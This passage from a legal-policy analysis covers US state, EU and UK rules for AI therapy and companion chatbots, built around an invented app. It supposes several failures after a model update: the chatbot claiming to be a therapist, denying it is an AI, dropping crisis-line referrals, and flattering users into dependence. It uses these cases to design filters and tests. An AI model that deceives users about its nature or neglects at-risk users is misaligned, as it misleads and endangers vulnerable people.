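If the deployer advertised the invented app as "AI therapy for low mood", it would break the law in Illinois, Maine and Vermont, and from January in Rhode Island, because no licensed person conducts the sessions. Nevada and Colorado forbid the claim itself. In Tennessee, the ad's legality depends on whether offering "therapy" amounts to representing the app as a professional. In California, the word "therapy" alone may not violate AB 489 if the app makes clear that it is software and uses no protected title.

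Calling the same app "self-help exercises for low mood" removes most of the legal problems in the states that regulate claims. In Colorado, the deployer would add a notice that the app is no substitute for clinical care and make sure that it does not treat depression. In Nevada, the prompt would still matter. In Illinois, the deployer would still have to argue that a conversation can be self-help material, and that argument weakens as the app comes closer to an individual course of CBT. The deployer would need to change the prompt along with the label, as it would to keep the app a wellness product under FDA policy.

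If FDA authorised the app as a treatment for depression, its labelling would have to state that use, and in Illinois that statement would count as advertising therapy. The state's law has no exception for FDA-authorised products. Unless federal law pre-empts it, a company could complete a trial, win authorisation and still be unable to sell in Illinois, while a competitor kept selling an untested "self-help" product there.

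Therapy chatbots can conflict with state law even under the clinical supervision that FDA's advisers wanted. An Illinois psychologist could not let Limbic's AI voice agent conduct CBT sessions, even with clinicians ready to take over. A Colorado therapist could use it only while actively taking part in real time, and reviewing the session afterwards would not be enough.

### When a new model ignores the prompt

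Suppose the deployer labels its chatbot as self-help and writes a prompt that forbids therapeutic advice and professional titles. The model developer then releases a new version under the same general name. The chatbot now guides some users through treatment for depression, and a few of its replies begin "as your therapist".

In Nevada the deployer has a good defence at first. The ban on statements by the system applies only to a provider that "knowingly" causes or programs the system to make them, and a deployer whose prompt forbids therapy has hardly programmed the app specifically to provide it. The defence weakens if the deployer leaves the model in place after complaints or test results reveal the new behaviour. It does not cover inaccurate advertisements, because the ban on the company's own statements is not limited to those made "knowingly".

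The Illinois act does not require knowledge or intent. The deployer could argue that a service "provided to" treat or improve mental health must have that purpose, and that advice it forbade did not. But the deployer would still need the self-help exemption, because it offers the exercises to improve mood. It could lose that exemption over a reply containing "as your therapist" if a regulator counts the model's replies as part of what the app purports to offer. The deployer's lack of knowledge would then mainly affect the size of the penalty.

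California prohibits only the title or an implied licence, not the therapeutic advice, and AB 489 adds no knowledge requirement. If one in 10,000 of the app's 800,000 weekly replies claimed a licence, about nine of those 80 replies would go to Californians, and each of the nine would be a separate violation. Colorado forbids a person to "use" certain phrases in an AI system's outputs. It is open to argument whether a deployer "uses" a phrase that the model produced against instructions. Colorado's confidentiality rule is the easiest of its rules to break by accident, because a warmer model might reassure a frightened user that whatever she says will stay between them.

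These laws barely apply to the model developer, which sells access to a general model and does not offer therapy to the public in Illinois. It may count as a provider in Nevada, where the phrase "operates or provides" is broad, but it did not program the model for therapy and does not know what one small app is doing.

California's law has the strongest basis for holding the foundation model's developer liable. Developers and deployers face "the same oversight and enforcement", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025). But the law applies to whoever develops the system that uses a licensed professional's title, and a court could decide that this system is the finished chatbot, which the deployer developed. Colorado leaves liability for defects attributable to a "developer or deployer" to existing consumer protection law and does not specify how to divide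 it between them.

A deployer can guard against false titles fairly easily. It can filter out replies in which the chatbot claims to be a therapist, and test nightly whether the chatbot says it holds a licence. Detecting when ordinary encouragement has turned into treatment is much harder, so the states that regulate only claims have set a rule that a prompt-only deployer can check its chatbot against.

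### Enforcement and company responses

Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have penalised a company under its new law. Pennsylvania brought the best-known case under older rules, suing Character.AI over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists and alleging unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Ruttenberg's *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026). The Medical Board of California expected to work with the state's consumer affairs department on an enforcement code for AB 489, according to the board's *Legislative Analysis* (2025).

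The Colorado Legislative Council Staff does not seem to expect many cases. Its *HB 26-1195* (2026) forecast minimal revenue and minimal extra work for the state.

Companies have responded even without penalties. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash, Slingshot AI's app, saw a message that legislation had banned apps like it and a request to email their legislators. Earkick, another app maker, stayed available in Illinois but stopped using the language of therapy and described its product as a chatbot for self-care. Relabelling an app this way may leave users with the same conversations as before.

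### Whether the laws help

Deception is the best-supported reason for these laws. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening and reassures users who report anxiety or sadness. A person in distress may reasonably assume from the name that the character is trained and accountable. A small notice that the character is an AI doesn't remove the misleading name, so a rule against the name makes sense.

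The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-NV) campaigned for the state's law. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* objects to platforms that claim to offer therapy "without credentials, oversight, or accountability". The chapter's members compete with these products, but the argument for licensing doesn't depend on their interest. A board can examine a therapist, hear complaints and take away the licence, and the person who passed the exam is the one who sees the patient. A provider may replace a hosted model between sessions, so the user may not be talking to the version that passed a test.

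Supporters also cite deaths. In a statement from the Colorado House Democrats, Senator Judy Amabile, a sponsor of Colorado's law, pointed to lawsuits over "wrongful and horrifying deaths." The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) refers to tragic outcomes after companion chatbots purported to give therapeutic advice. These cases justify concern about what chatbots tell suicidal people, but they are weaker support for laws aimed at products sold as therapy, because a companion or general assistant can give the same dangerous reply without claiming to be a therapist.

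Opponents worry most about access. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada could prematurely deny residents "a new form of safe and effective treatment". FDA has not yet recognized any chatbot as safe and effective, so it is uncertain what residents would lose. Still, nearly one-third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, SB 903's author, who cited the shortage to explain why people turn to chatbots.

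Some of those people will use a general assistant if purpose-built apps leave their state. Nobody seems to have measured how many did so in Illinois, and the switch could make people safer or less safe. In Stamatis and colleagues' tests, Ash gave fewer potentially harmful replies than three GPT-5 models, although most of the researchers worked for Ash's maker. Supporters can point out that self-help apps remain legal. This defense is stronger in Colorado, which names the permitted tools, than in Illinois, where a cautious company can't tell whether its chatbot qualifies.

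Free-speech challenges would probably threaten the broad bans more than the rules on titles, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a category with less protection, but it left states free to regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. Talk therapy is hard to classify under that distinction because the treatment consists of speech. Courts also have not settled whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

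Rules against false titles are easier to justify than a ban on the service, because they target a clear deception and take little away from users. A ban is defensible while nobody has shown that an unsupervised chatbot can treat depression safely, but it should exempt products that later pass FDA review. Illinois could add this exemption without weakening its protection against untested apps.

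## State laws on how chatbots must behave

More states regulate how chatbots behave than restrict who may offer therapy. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists 16 chatbot laws that 15 states had enacted by the summer, and California and New York have each added another since. Utah's law is for mental health chatbots. Most of the others cover companion chatbots, which talk in a human-like way and can keep up a relationship with the user.

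### Which chatbots the laws cover

Utah's law took effect on 7 May 2025. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The definition applies only if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that the chatbot can provide therapy or help someone manage or treat a mental health condition. It excludes apps that only deliver scripted exercises and tools that only match people with human therapists.

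The invented app meets this definition if the deployer advertises it for depression or anxiety. It may also qualify under the stress advertisement, because what a reasonable person would believe depends partly on how the app talks. A wellness product that FDA leaves alone can therefore have legal duties in Utah.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), in force since January 2026, has a looser test. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, some video game characters and some smart speakers, but not health apps. Almost any current foundation model can act like a friend, even if the deployer didn't build the app to be one. If every session started afresh, the deployer could argue that the app can't sustain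 a relationship, but the app would then forget which exercises the user had practised.

New York's 2025 law was among the first on companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. It applies to systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. An app that opens with "How did you sleep after yesterday's argument?" does all three.

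Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The law firm Hunton (2026) lists "narrowly tailored educational tools" among Washington's exclusions. A chatbot that teaches a CBT course might qualify if it kept to its lessons, but the underlying foundation model may stray from them. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* says both states struggled to separate companions from customer service bots, so a deployer should not rely on fine distinctions in either definition.

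| Law and start date | Company responsible | Main duties | Penalty or damages | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452, May 2025 (mental health chatbots) | Supplier | AI notices; limits on sharing data and on advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation | The state |
| New York S 3008C, November 2025 (companions) | Operator | AI notice at the start and every three hours; crisis referral | Up to $15,000 a day | Attorney general |
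| California SB 243, January 2026 (companions) | Operator | AI notice if users could be misled; published crisis protocol; break reminders for known minors; yearly reports from July 2027 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured users |
| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 (companions) | Operator | AI notice every three hours, or hourly for minors; protocols for suicide risk and eating disorders | Actual damages, with a possible increase capped at $25,000 | Injured users and the state |
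| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 (companions) | Operator | AI notice; suicide protocol; no simulated romance or emotional dependence with minors | Statutory damages | Injured users |
| New York S 9051B, January 2027 (chatbots used by minors) | Provider | Age checks; ban on twelve categories of feature for minors | Up to $25,000 | Attorney general |

Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act and lets courts award up to triple damages, subject to a cap, according to the legal news site Mondaq. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks Oregon's private right to sue goes further because it includes statutory damages, which users can collect without proving how much they lost.

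These laws place most duties on the deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to users. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies licensing a chatbot may have "limited visibility and control over the full capabilities and design". Utah's definition of a supplier comes from its consumer sales law and can cover companies that never deal directly with consumers. A regulator could try to apply that definition to the model developer, but the developer sells a general model and doesn't offer it as a mental health chatbot.

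### Utah's defence for suppliers with a written policy

A therapy chatbot can also expose its supplier to a charge of practising without a licence. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the text of HB 452, created an affirmative defence to charges under the state's professional licensing law. To use it, the supplier has to prove that it:

- created, maintained and implemented a written policy with the required contents
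- keeps records of how it developed and implemented the chatbot
- filed the policy with the Division of Professional Licensing
- complied with the policy at the time of the alleged violation

The records must describe the "foundation models used in development", the training data, privacy compliance, data practices and the supplier's continuing efforts to keep the chatbot accurate, reliable, fair and safe. The deployer of the invented app can name its model in one line, but it knows little about the model's training data. The statute is unclear on whether the deployer could just record that it used no training data of its own.

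The policy must describe 15 procedures, including how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. The supplier must also test the chatbot before release "and regularly thereafter" to ensure its output poses no more risk than therapy with a licensed professional. This standard is demanding, and it is unclear what result would meet it, because deployers have no agreed failure rate for human therapists to compare with their chatbot's.

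HB 452 does not mention a change of foundation model. "Used in development" could mean only the model the deployer first built the app with. But the supplier has to maintain its records and describe continuing safety work, so the better reading is that the records should also name the current model. The statute sets no deadline for adding a new model to the records and doesn't expressly require a test before the switch.

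Suppose the deployer's policy promises a test at the start of each quarter. The general name moves to a new model on 3 February, and on 10 March the app gives a user something close to psychotherapy. The next test is due on 1 April. The deployer can argue that the defence holds because it followed its policy, even though nobody has tested the new model. The state could reply that leaving a model untested for five weeks of use does not "ensure" anything.

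A more careful policy could leave the deployer worse off. If the deployer promises to test every model before users receive it, it breaks that promise as soon as the general model name it uses points to a new version, and it may lose the defence. A company could respond by promising less, but it would do better to pin a specific version so that it can keep the stronger promise. Utah could remove the incentive to promise less by requiring a test before each planned model change and promptly after any unplanned one.

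Filing adds little outside scrutiny. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *Mental Health Chatbot Policy Filing Form* (2026) requires a $400 fee and a copy of the policy, but has no field for the foundation model. The form states that suppliers must promptly submit revisions, whereas the statute uses "may". A new model might not change the policy's wording, and the deployer would then have no revision to submit.

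FDA or an Illinois regulator could also cite the Utah form, though it wouldn't settle an app's intended use. The signatory certifies that the product meets Utah's definition of a mental health chatbot, and the division treats the application as a public record. A deployer that files the form but tells FDA its app is only for stress would have signed a statement that it claims the app can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe it can.

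Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots* limits the defence to state actions under two subsections of the licensing law. The defence does not protect suppliers that break the separate rules on AI notices, data and advertising, or suppliers sued by injured users.

### Sending Utah users' messages to a model developer

Utah prohibits a chatbot supplier from sharing users' identifiable health information, or anything users type, with a third party. A prompt-only chatbot sends every message to the model developer, so the design would be illegal without an exception.

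The law does allow a supplier to share health information with a model developer if the chatbot needs that information to work. The two companies must have a contract, and both must follow federal health privacy rules as if the supplier were a clinic and the developer its contractor. The supplier therefore needs a developer that will accept those terms. It should also check that the storage settings meet them, since keeping a response for 30 days may not be necessary for the app to work.

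The exception covers "individually identifiable health information" but does not mention other user input. Read literally, it allows the deployer to send the model "I can't get out of bed" with the user's name attached, but not "What's the capital of Peru?" The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, and a regulator would probably read the exception more broadly. The deployer could reduce the risk by removing names before sending messages, although people often identify themselves through what they describe.

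Utah's advertising rule is easier for the invented app to follow, because the app carries no adverts. Under the rule, a supplier may not use what a person writes to choose or tailor an advert, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. If the model recommends a brand of sleeping aid and nobody has paid for the recommendation, that probably isn't advertising, but the deployer would still want to prevent it.

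### What a prompt can do and what needs code

A system prompt can instruct the model to say that it is an AI and to give a crisis number, but the model may not always do so. Ordinary code can show a fixed notice every time a condition is met, and programmers can test every condition in advance.

| Duty | With a prompt alone | With code outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice before first use (Utah) | Impossible, because the model has not yet received a message | A screen that the user must pass |
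| AI notice after seven days away (Utah) | Unreliable; the model does not know the date of the last visit unless the app supplies it | A stored date and a fixed notice |
| Honest answer when a user asks about AI (Utah) | Usually works | A permanent label and a filter that blocks denials |
| Reminders every one or three hours | Unreliable; the model has no clock of its own | A timer |
| Referral to a crisis service | Works in many cases | A detector that triggers a fixed message |
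| Preventing replies that encourage self-harm (California) | Works in many cases | A filter on replies |
| Counting crisis referrals (California) | Impossible | A log entry whenever the app shows a referral |
| Avoiding emotional dependence in minors (Oregon) | Partly works | Age checks; filters catch only blatant cases |

California's SB 243 requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, as well as a referral when a user expresses such thoughts. The invented app's existing crisis detector covers only the referral, because it checks what users write but not what the model replies. The deployer could count its system prompt as the rest of the protocol, but a filter on replies would be safer and easier to describe on its website, where California requires it to publish the details.

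California's yearly reports are also easier to produce if code, rather than the model, issues crisis referrals. From July 2027 an operator must report how many crisis referrals it issued in the previous calendar year. The deployer can easily count the fixed messages that its detector triggered. If the model also writes helpline numbers into its replies, the deployer has to search 800,000 replies a week to count those. The first report will cover 2026, so a deployer that did not count referrals during that year will have to work out the number from its logs.

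Enforcing a rule in code can also cause harm if the deployer doesn't consider the conversation. California requires operators to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours. A timer might show that reminder just as a teenager describes a plan to kill himself. The app should keep the chat open and either show the reminder early or place it beside the helpline.

MultiState reports that Washington's law requires operators to have protocols for identifying eating disorders as well as suicidal thoughts. The invented app looks only for suicide risk, so it would need a new detector. A word list would be unreliable for ambiguous messages, such as the request for a low-calorie lunch.

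Some duties concern the model's overall manner. Gluck and Fryc classify Washington's law as addressing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. A chatbot can make someone dependent on it without any single sentence being wrong, so a filter that checks one reply at a time will miss much of the problem. The deployer can ask for less flattery in the prompt, but it would have to test long conversations to see whether that worked.

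### Minors in an app for adults

The deployer offers its app only to adults, but some teenagers will use it anyway. SB 243's duties towards minors apply when the operator "knows" that a user is a minor. If a girl types that she is in ninth grade, the model receives that information, but whether anyone at the company knows it is debatable. Code that searches for such statements would strengthen the case that the deployer knows, which gives a cynical company a reason not to search. A responsible company would search anyway, end the session if it found that the user was a minor, and give her a helpline and advice on where else to go.

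New York's new law gives providers less room to say they did not know a user was a minor. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must use several methods of checking age, including at least one that does not rely on government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards. A box marked "I am over 18" is unlikely to be enough. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the banned features include pretending to be human and building emotional dependency, and that the state will run a website for complaints.

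California extended its rules on 10 September with SB 1119. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law limits minors' time with chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that operators must assess risks to children every year and undergo an independent audit, whose report stays confidential. If a chatbot calls its model by a general name rather than a specific version, the yearly assessment could be out of date within weeks.

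Alerting parents requires code and a contact address, and a prompt can't supply either. Mistakes in this duty are also the hardest to undo, because a teenager could die if an alert is missed, and a false alert could reveal a private conversation to a parent who is contributing to the teenager's problems.

### When an update makes the app deny being an AI

Suppose the general model name starts pointing to a warmer model. A lonely user asks, "Is there a real person there?" and the app replies, "Yes, I'm here, and I'm real," even though the system prompt still tells it to say that it is an AI.

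A chatbot that denies being an AI when a user asks violates Utah's law, which requires the supplier to "cause" the chatbot to disclose that it is one. The law has no exception for a supplier that didn't know about the denial. If the app's 40,000 users are spread evenly across the country, about 400 are in Utah. Suppose 20 of them ask the question each week. If the old model answered wrongly 1% of the time, the supplier could expect one violation every five weeks. If the new model does so 20% of the time, the supplier could expect four a week, with fines of up to $10,000. A filter that caught 90% of the denials would reduce this to about one violation every two and a half weeks.

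A permanent label reading "You are talking to an AI" would also help. The deployer could argue that the label counts as disclosure when the user asks, but a regulator may not find the label clear if the chatbot contradicts it.

A chatbot's false denial that it is an AI has different consequences in different states. In California, the deployer must give adults an AI notice only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, so an app that needed no notice may need one after its foundation model changes. New York's 2025 law requires notices at fixed times, which a timer can deliver whatever the model outputs in between. A false denial could still break general consumer protection law and, from January, New York's law on minors.

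### When an update drops the crisis line

Suppose instead that the new model gives the crisis number only half the time when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The app has about 60 at-risk users a week.

If the deployer relied on the prompt alone, 30 of the 60 people would get no number, including three or four Californians. With a detector that catches 54 of the 60 and shows them the number itself, only the other six would depend on the model. The update would then leave three people a week without the number, a tenth as many as before, including about one Californian every three weeks.

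SB 243 requires the operator to "maintain" a crisis protocol, so it is arguable whether a single failure violates the law. An operator with a working detector could argue that it maintained its protocol even though the detector missed one veiled hint. That argument would be much harder to make if the whole protocol was a sentence in the prompt that the model had stopped following. An injured user can claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, which would usually be far larger after a suicide attempt.

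Utah's conduct rules do not separately require suppliers to show a crisis line. But a supplier that wants the licensing defence must have a policy for responding to acute risk in real time and must have followed it. The deployer could therefore also lose its defence if an update silently disables the response.

### ElizaChat and supervised relief

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that relaxes how a state rule applies to a particular AI product while the state supervises it. TechBuzz News (2024) reported in December, before Utah passed HB 452, that the office had signed its first such agreement, with ElizaChat. The company makes an app that schools can offer to teenagers to help them manage emotions, relationships and goals.

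The agreement gave ElizaChat 30 days to correct any instance of the app providing mental health therapy, which requires a licence in Utah. The company had to connect affected users with licensed therapists and pass severe cases to trusted adults. Consumer protection law continued to apply. ElizaChat was to begin with trusted testers, including the state office, and add users gradually.

This arrangement suits changes to the foundation model better than HB 452 does, because a company whose chatbot starts giving therapy after an update has time to find and fix the fault before it faces a penalty. The thirty-day grace period applied to lapses into therapy, while the duty to escalate severe cases applied throughout, which matters because thirty days would be far too long for a failure to recognise suicide risk.

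The Utah Office of AI Policy's page *ElizaChat* describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, limits on topics and regular reports on performance, safety and outcomes. The pilot is evidence that a state can write such an agreement, but the page gives no results, so it doesn't show whether students benefited. Schools have adults on hand to receive an alert, while the invented app's users are at home and the deployer may not know where they live.

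According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a first pilot period can last up to 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. The office needs approval from the agency that enforces the rule in question. The office audits the company during the pilot and can end the agreement at any time. The agreement does not protect the company from lawsuits.

Utah's newer medical pilots are stricter. In those that let AI recommend new treatments, two physicians at first approve every prescription. A company can apply for lighter review only after its system has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, with no missed safety stops. A severe adverse event or critical failure returns the system to full human review. A similar agreement for a therapy chatbot could also require full review whenever the foundation model changes, at least for conversations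 that involve risk. The state would then have evidence about each model the chatbot uses, not just the first.

### Where federal pre-emption stands

Companies that dislike the patchwork of state laws hope that federal law will pre-empt, or override, them. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. According to slides from the law firm FKKS, the order does not itself pre-empt any state law, and its plan for a national standard would spare laws on children's safety. The White House followed the order in March 2026 with a framework for federal legislation.

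The order also set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. FKKS reported no activity from it in the months after the framework appeared, and it is not known to have sued over a state chatbot law as of December 2026. The promise to exempt children's safety laws would protect Oregon's rule on romance with minors, but not necessarily the rules that matter most to the invented app, Utah's notices to adults and New York's 2025 law.

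Gluck and Fryc report that by the summer the House had passed the KIDS Act, which would require AI notices every three hours, and Senate committees had approved the CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act. None is known to have become law. Their effect on state laws would depend on how any pre-emption clause is worded. Washington State could keep its hourly reminders for minors if Congress set a minimum standard, but might have to drop them if Congress set a single national rule.

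A deployer with an FDA-authorised device could also argue that federal law overrides state rules, because the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars states from imposing requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that differ from or add to federal ones. The Supreme Court refused to apply this bar to a device that reached the market through a 510(k) in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), but applied it to one with premarket approval in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A chatbot authorised through De Novo would fall somewhere between the two. If FDA required a particular crisis message, the deployer could plausibly resist a state's demand for a different one. It would have a weaker case against a general duty to disclose that the chatbot is an AI. A wellness app that FDA does not regulate could not use this argument.

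## How the European Union and the United Kingdom treat the same product

A deployer that offers the invented app in the European Union (EU) must follow the EU's AI Act, and also device law if the app has a medical purpose. Unlike US law, the AI Act also gives model developers duties towards the companies that build on their models. The United Kingdom has no AI Act, and Great Britain still uses device rules that the EU has replaced.

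### Class, certificate and changes under EU device law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, predict, treat or alleviate disease. Under the MDR, a product's intended purpose is what the manufacturer states in its label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. The FDA also considers the product's design and how it is distributed, so the manufacturer's statements carry more weight in the EU. If a change to the underlying model made a stress app start naming disorders, the deployer could argue more easily in the EU than in the US that the intended purpose had not changed.

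Rule 11 of the regulation decides the class of most medical software. Software is in Class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It rises to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. *Digital Mental Health Technology*, guidance from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), concludes that almost all mental health software that qualifies as a device will be at least Class IIa in the EU. The invented app's deployer should expect an argument over whether the app belongs in a higher class, because a badly handled suicidal crisis can end in death.

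Rule 22 could also put the app in Class III. It covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The EU's guidance on medical software gives the example of cognitive therapy software that adapts its treatment of depression to its own diagnostic feedback. An app that scored a depression questionnaire every week and chose exercises to match would come close to that example. A chatbot might too if its new model began assessing how depressed each user was, even though nobody had designed it to.

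Manufacturers of devices in Class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reads the technical documentation for a sample of Class IIa products and for every Class III product. Manufacturers certify most Class I devices themselves.

The manufacturer must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. For a Class III device, it also needs approval before any change that could affect safety or performance. The EU's most detailed guidance on "significant" changes, written for devices certified under its older directives, counts a changed algorithm or a new diagnostic feature as significant, but not a security update or an error correction. By analogy, a notified body would probably treat a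 new foundation model as significant. The deployer could report the switch in advance only if it had pinned the old model.

### What applies in December 2026

Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The depression version of the app would be high-risk, but the stress version generally would not. The Act also lists some stand-alone systems as high-risk, including those that infer emotions from biometric data. Typed text is not biometric data, but a recorded voice can be, so a company offering therapy by voice should check this category too.

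The high-risk rules, which cover risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, do not yet apply. The amendments that postponed them entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

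| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation, including Rule 11 | In force |
| Documentation from model developers (Article 53) | In force for models released since 2 August 2025; from 2 August 2027 for older ones |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI (Article 50) | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of generated text (Article 50) | In force; since 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
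| High-risk rules for devices, including agreements with suppliers (Article 25) | From 2 August 2028 |
| Revision of the Medical Device Regulation | Proposed in December 2025 |

*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the December date for marking text. A company that builds its chatbot only by writing a prompt may need the model developer's help to comply, because only the company running the model can build a watermark into the way the model selects words.

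The European Commission had proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act, but the Council and the Parliament agreed in May 2026 to keep them in, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Manufacturers therefore still have to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. Morgan Lewis expects this to disappoint some (*Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments*, 2026). Manufacturers should not need two separate assessments, though, because the AI Act assessment follows the procedure in device law (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*).

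A high-risk system put on the market before the new rules apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. The maker of a scanner might keep this exemption for years, but a chatbot could lose it the first time its deployer replaces the foundation model, perhaps within a year.

Lawyers disagree about how the proposed revision of EU device law would classify software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software would move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* interprets the new Rule 11 as leaving almost all medical software in at least Class IIa. LexBlog notes that moving more software into Class I could reduce the number of products that count as high-risk under the AI Act. The deployer of a product that was no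 longer high-risk would have fewer requirements to show compliance with, but could no longer claim a supplier agreement under Article 25. The revision is not known to have become law.

### What a model developer has to hand over

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with the Act. At a minimum it covers:

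- the tasks the model is meant for and its acceptable use policy
- its release date, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- where applicable, the type and origin of its training and testing data

The duty applies whether or not the finished product is a device, so it also benefits makers of wellness chatbots. But developers may protect trade secrets, and those that release free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Developers also have more time to comply for older models, so the duty will never apply to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and will retire in January 2027.

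The minimum list omits the developer's own test results, which the deployer needs most. Article 53 requires the developer to document its evaluations. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and national authorities can request this documentation, but the deployer cannot. The developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the authorities, but they have no matching duty to tell customers.

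A voluntary code of practice, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, goes a little further. Signatories agree to update their documentation for new versions and to answer customers' requests for necessary further information, normally within 14 days. A deployer could ask whether a release had changed how the model replies to people who mention self-harm. The developer could still withhold trade secrets, and neither the code nor Article 53 entitles the deployer to advance notice of an update.

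If the developer refuses to provide the documentation, the deployer can complain to the AI Office. The Commission has had the power to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. A complaint is still unlikely to produce an answer before a 60-day retirement notice expires.

From August 2028, Article 25 will require the provider of a high-risk system, which for the invented app means the deployer, to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. A deployer could use it to ask for advance notice of model changes, a period when both the old and new versions are available, and results from self-harm tests, but the article does not require any of these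 terms. A large developer could offer every customer the same minimal contract, or it could prohibit high-risk uses altogether, much as Google's 2025 terms excluded products that needed a device regulator's clearance.

### Planning a model switch under the AI Act

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A deployer could therefore describe future model switches in its original documentation, with tests and limits like those in a US change control plan, and argue that a switch within those limits is not a substantial modification.

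Article 43 expressly protects changes planned in advance, but only for systems that "continue to learn" after release. A pinned model does not learn from the app's users, and the deployer eventually replaces it with another. The definition of a substantial modification is therefore a better basis for the deployer's argument. Whichever provision the deployer relies on, the notified body may still have to review the switch under device law. A deployer should agree with its notified body on acceptable tests and limits before applying for the first certificate.

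### A lighter class in Great Britain

The MHRA first published its mental health guidance in February 2025 and last updated it in July 2026. Under the guidance, whether a product counts as a device depends on whether it has a medical purpose and how much it does with data.

MHRA treats "low mood" as a medical target if the product's materials imply that its users may include people with diagnosable depression. It also considers a product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" to have a medical purpose. FDA lets a wellness product claim to help people live well with anxiety, but MHRA would probably treat the same claim as medical. If family doctors regularly recommend a wellbeing app for moderate depression, MHRA expects the company either to treat the app as a medical device or to ensure that the recommendations stop.

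The second test separates fixed content from interactive software. A set of lessons that users choose like chapters in a book is not a device, even if it has a medical purpose. The MHRA lists an "AI coach / companion / therapist" among the functions that meet the test. The invented app would therefore be a device when it treats depression, but its scripted fallback version might not be.

| Advertisement | EU | Great Britain |
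|---|---|---|
| "Daily exercises to help you manage stress" | Not a device, if nothing else points to a disorder | Not a device, on the same condition |
| "Practise your coping skills if you have been diagnosed with anxiety" | At least Class IIa | Probably Class I |
| "CBT for your depression, with no waiting list" | At least Class IIa; possibly Class III | Probably Class I; Class IIa if it also diagnoses |

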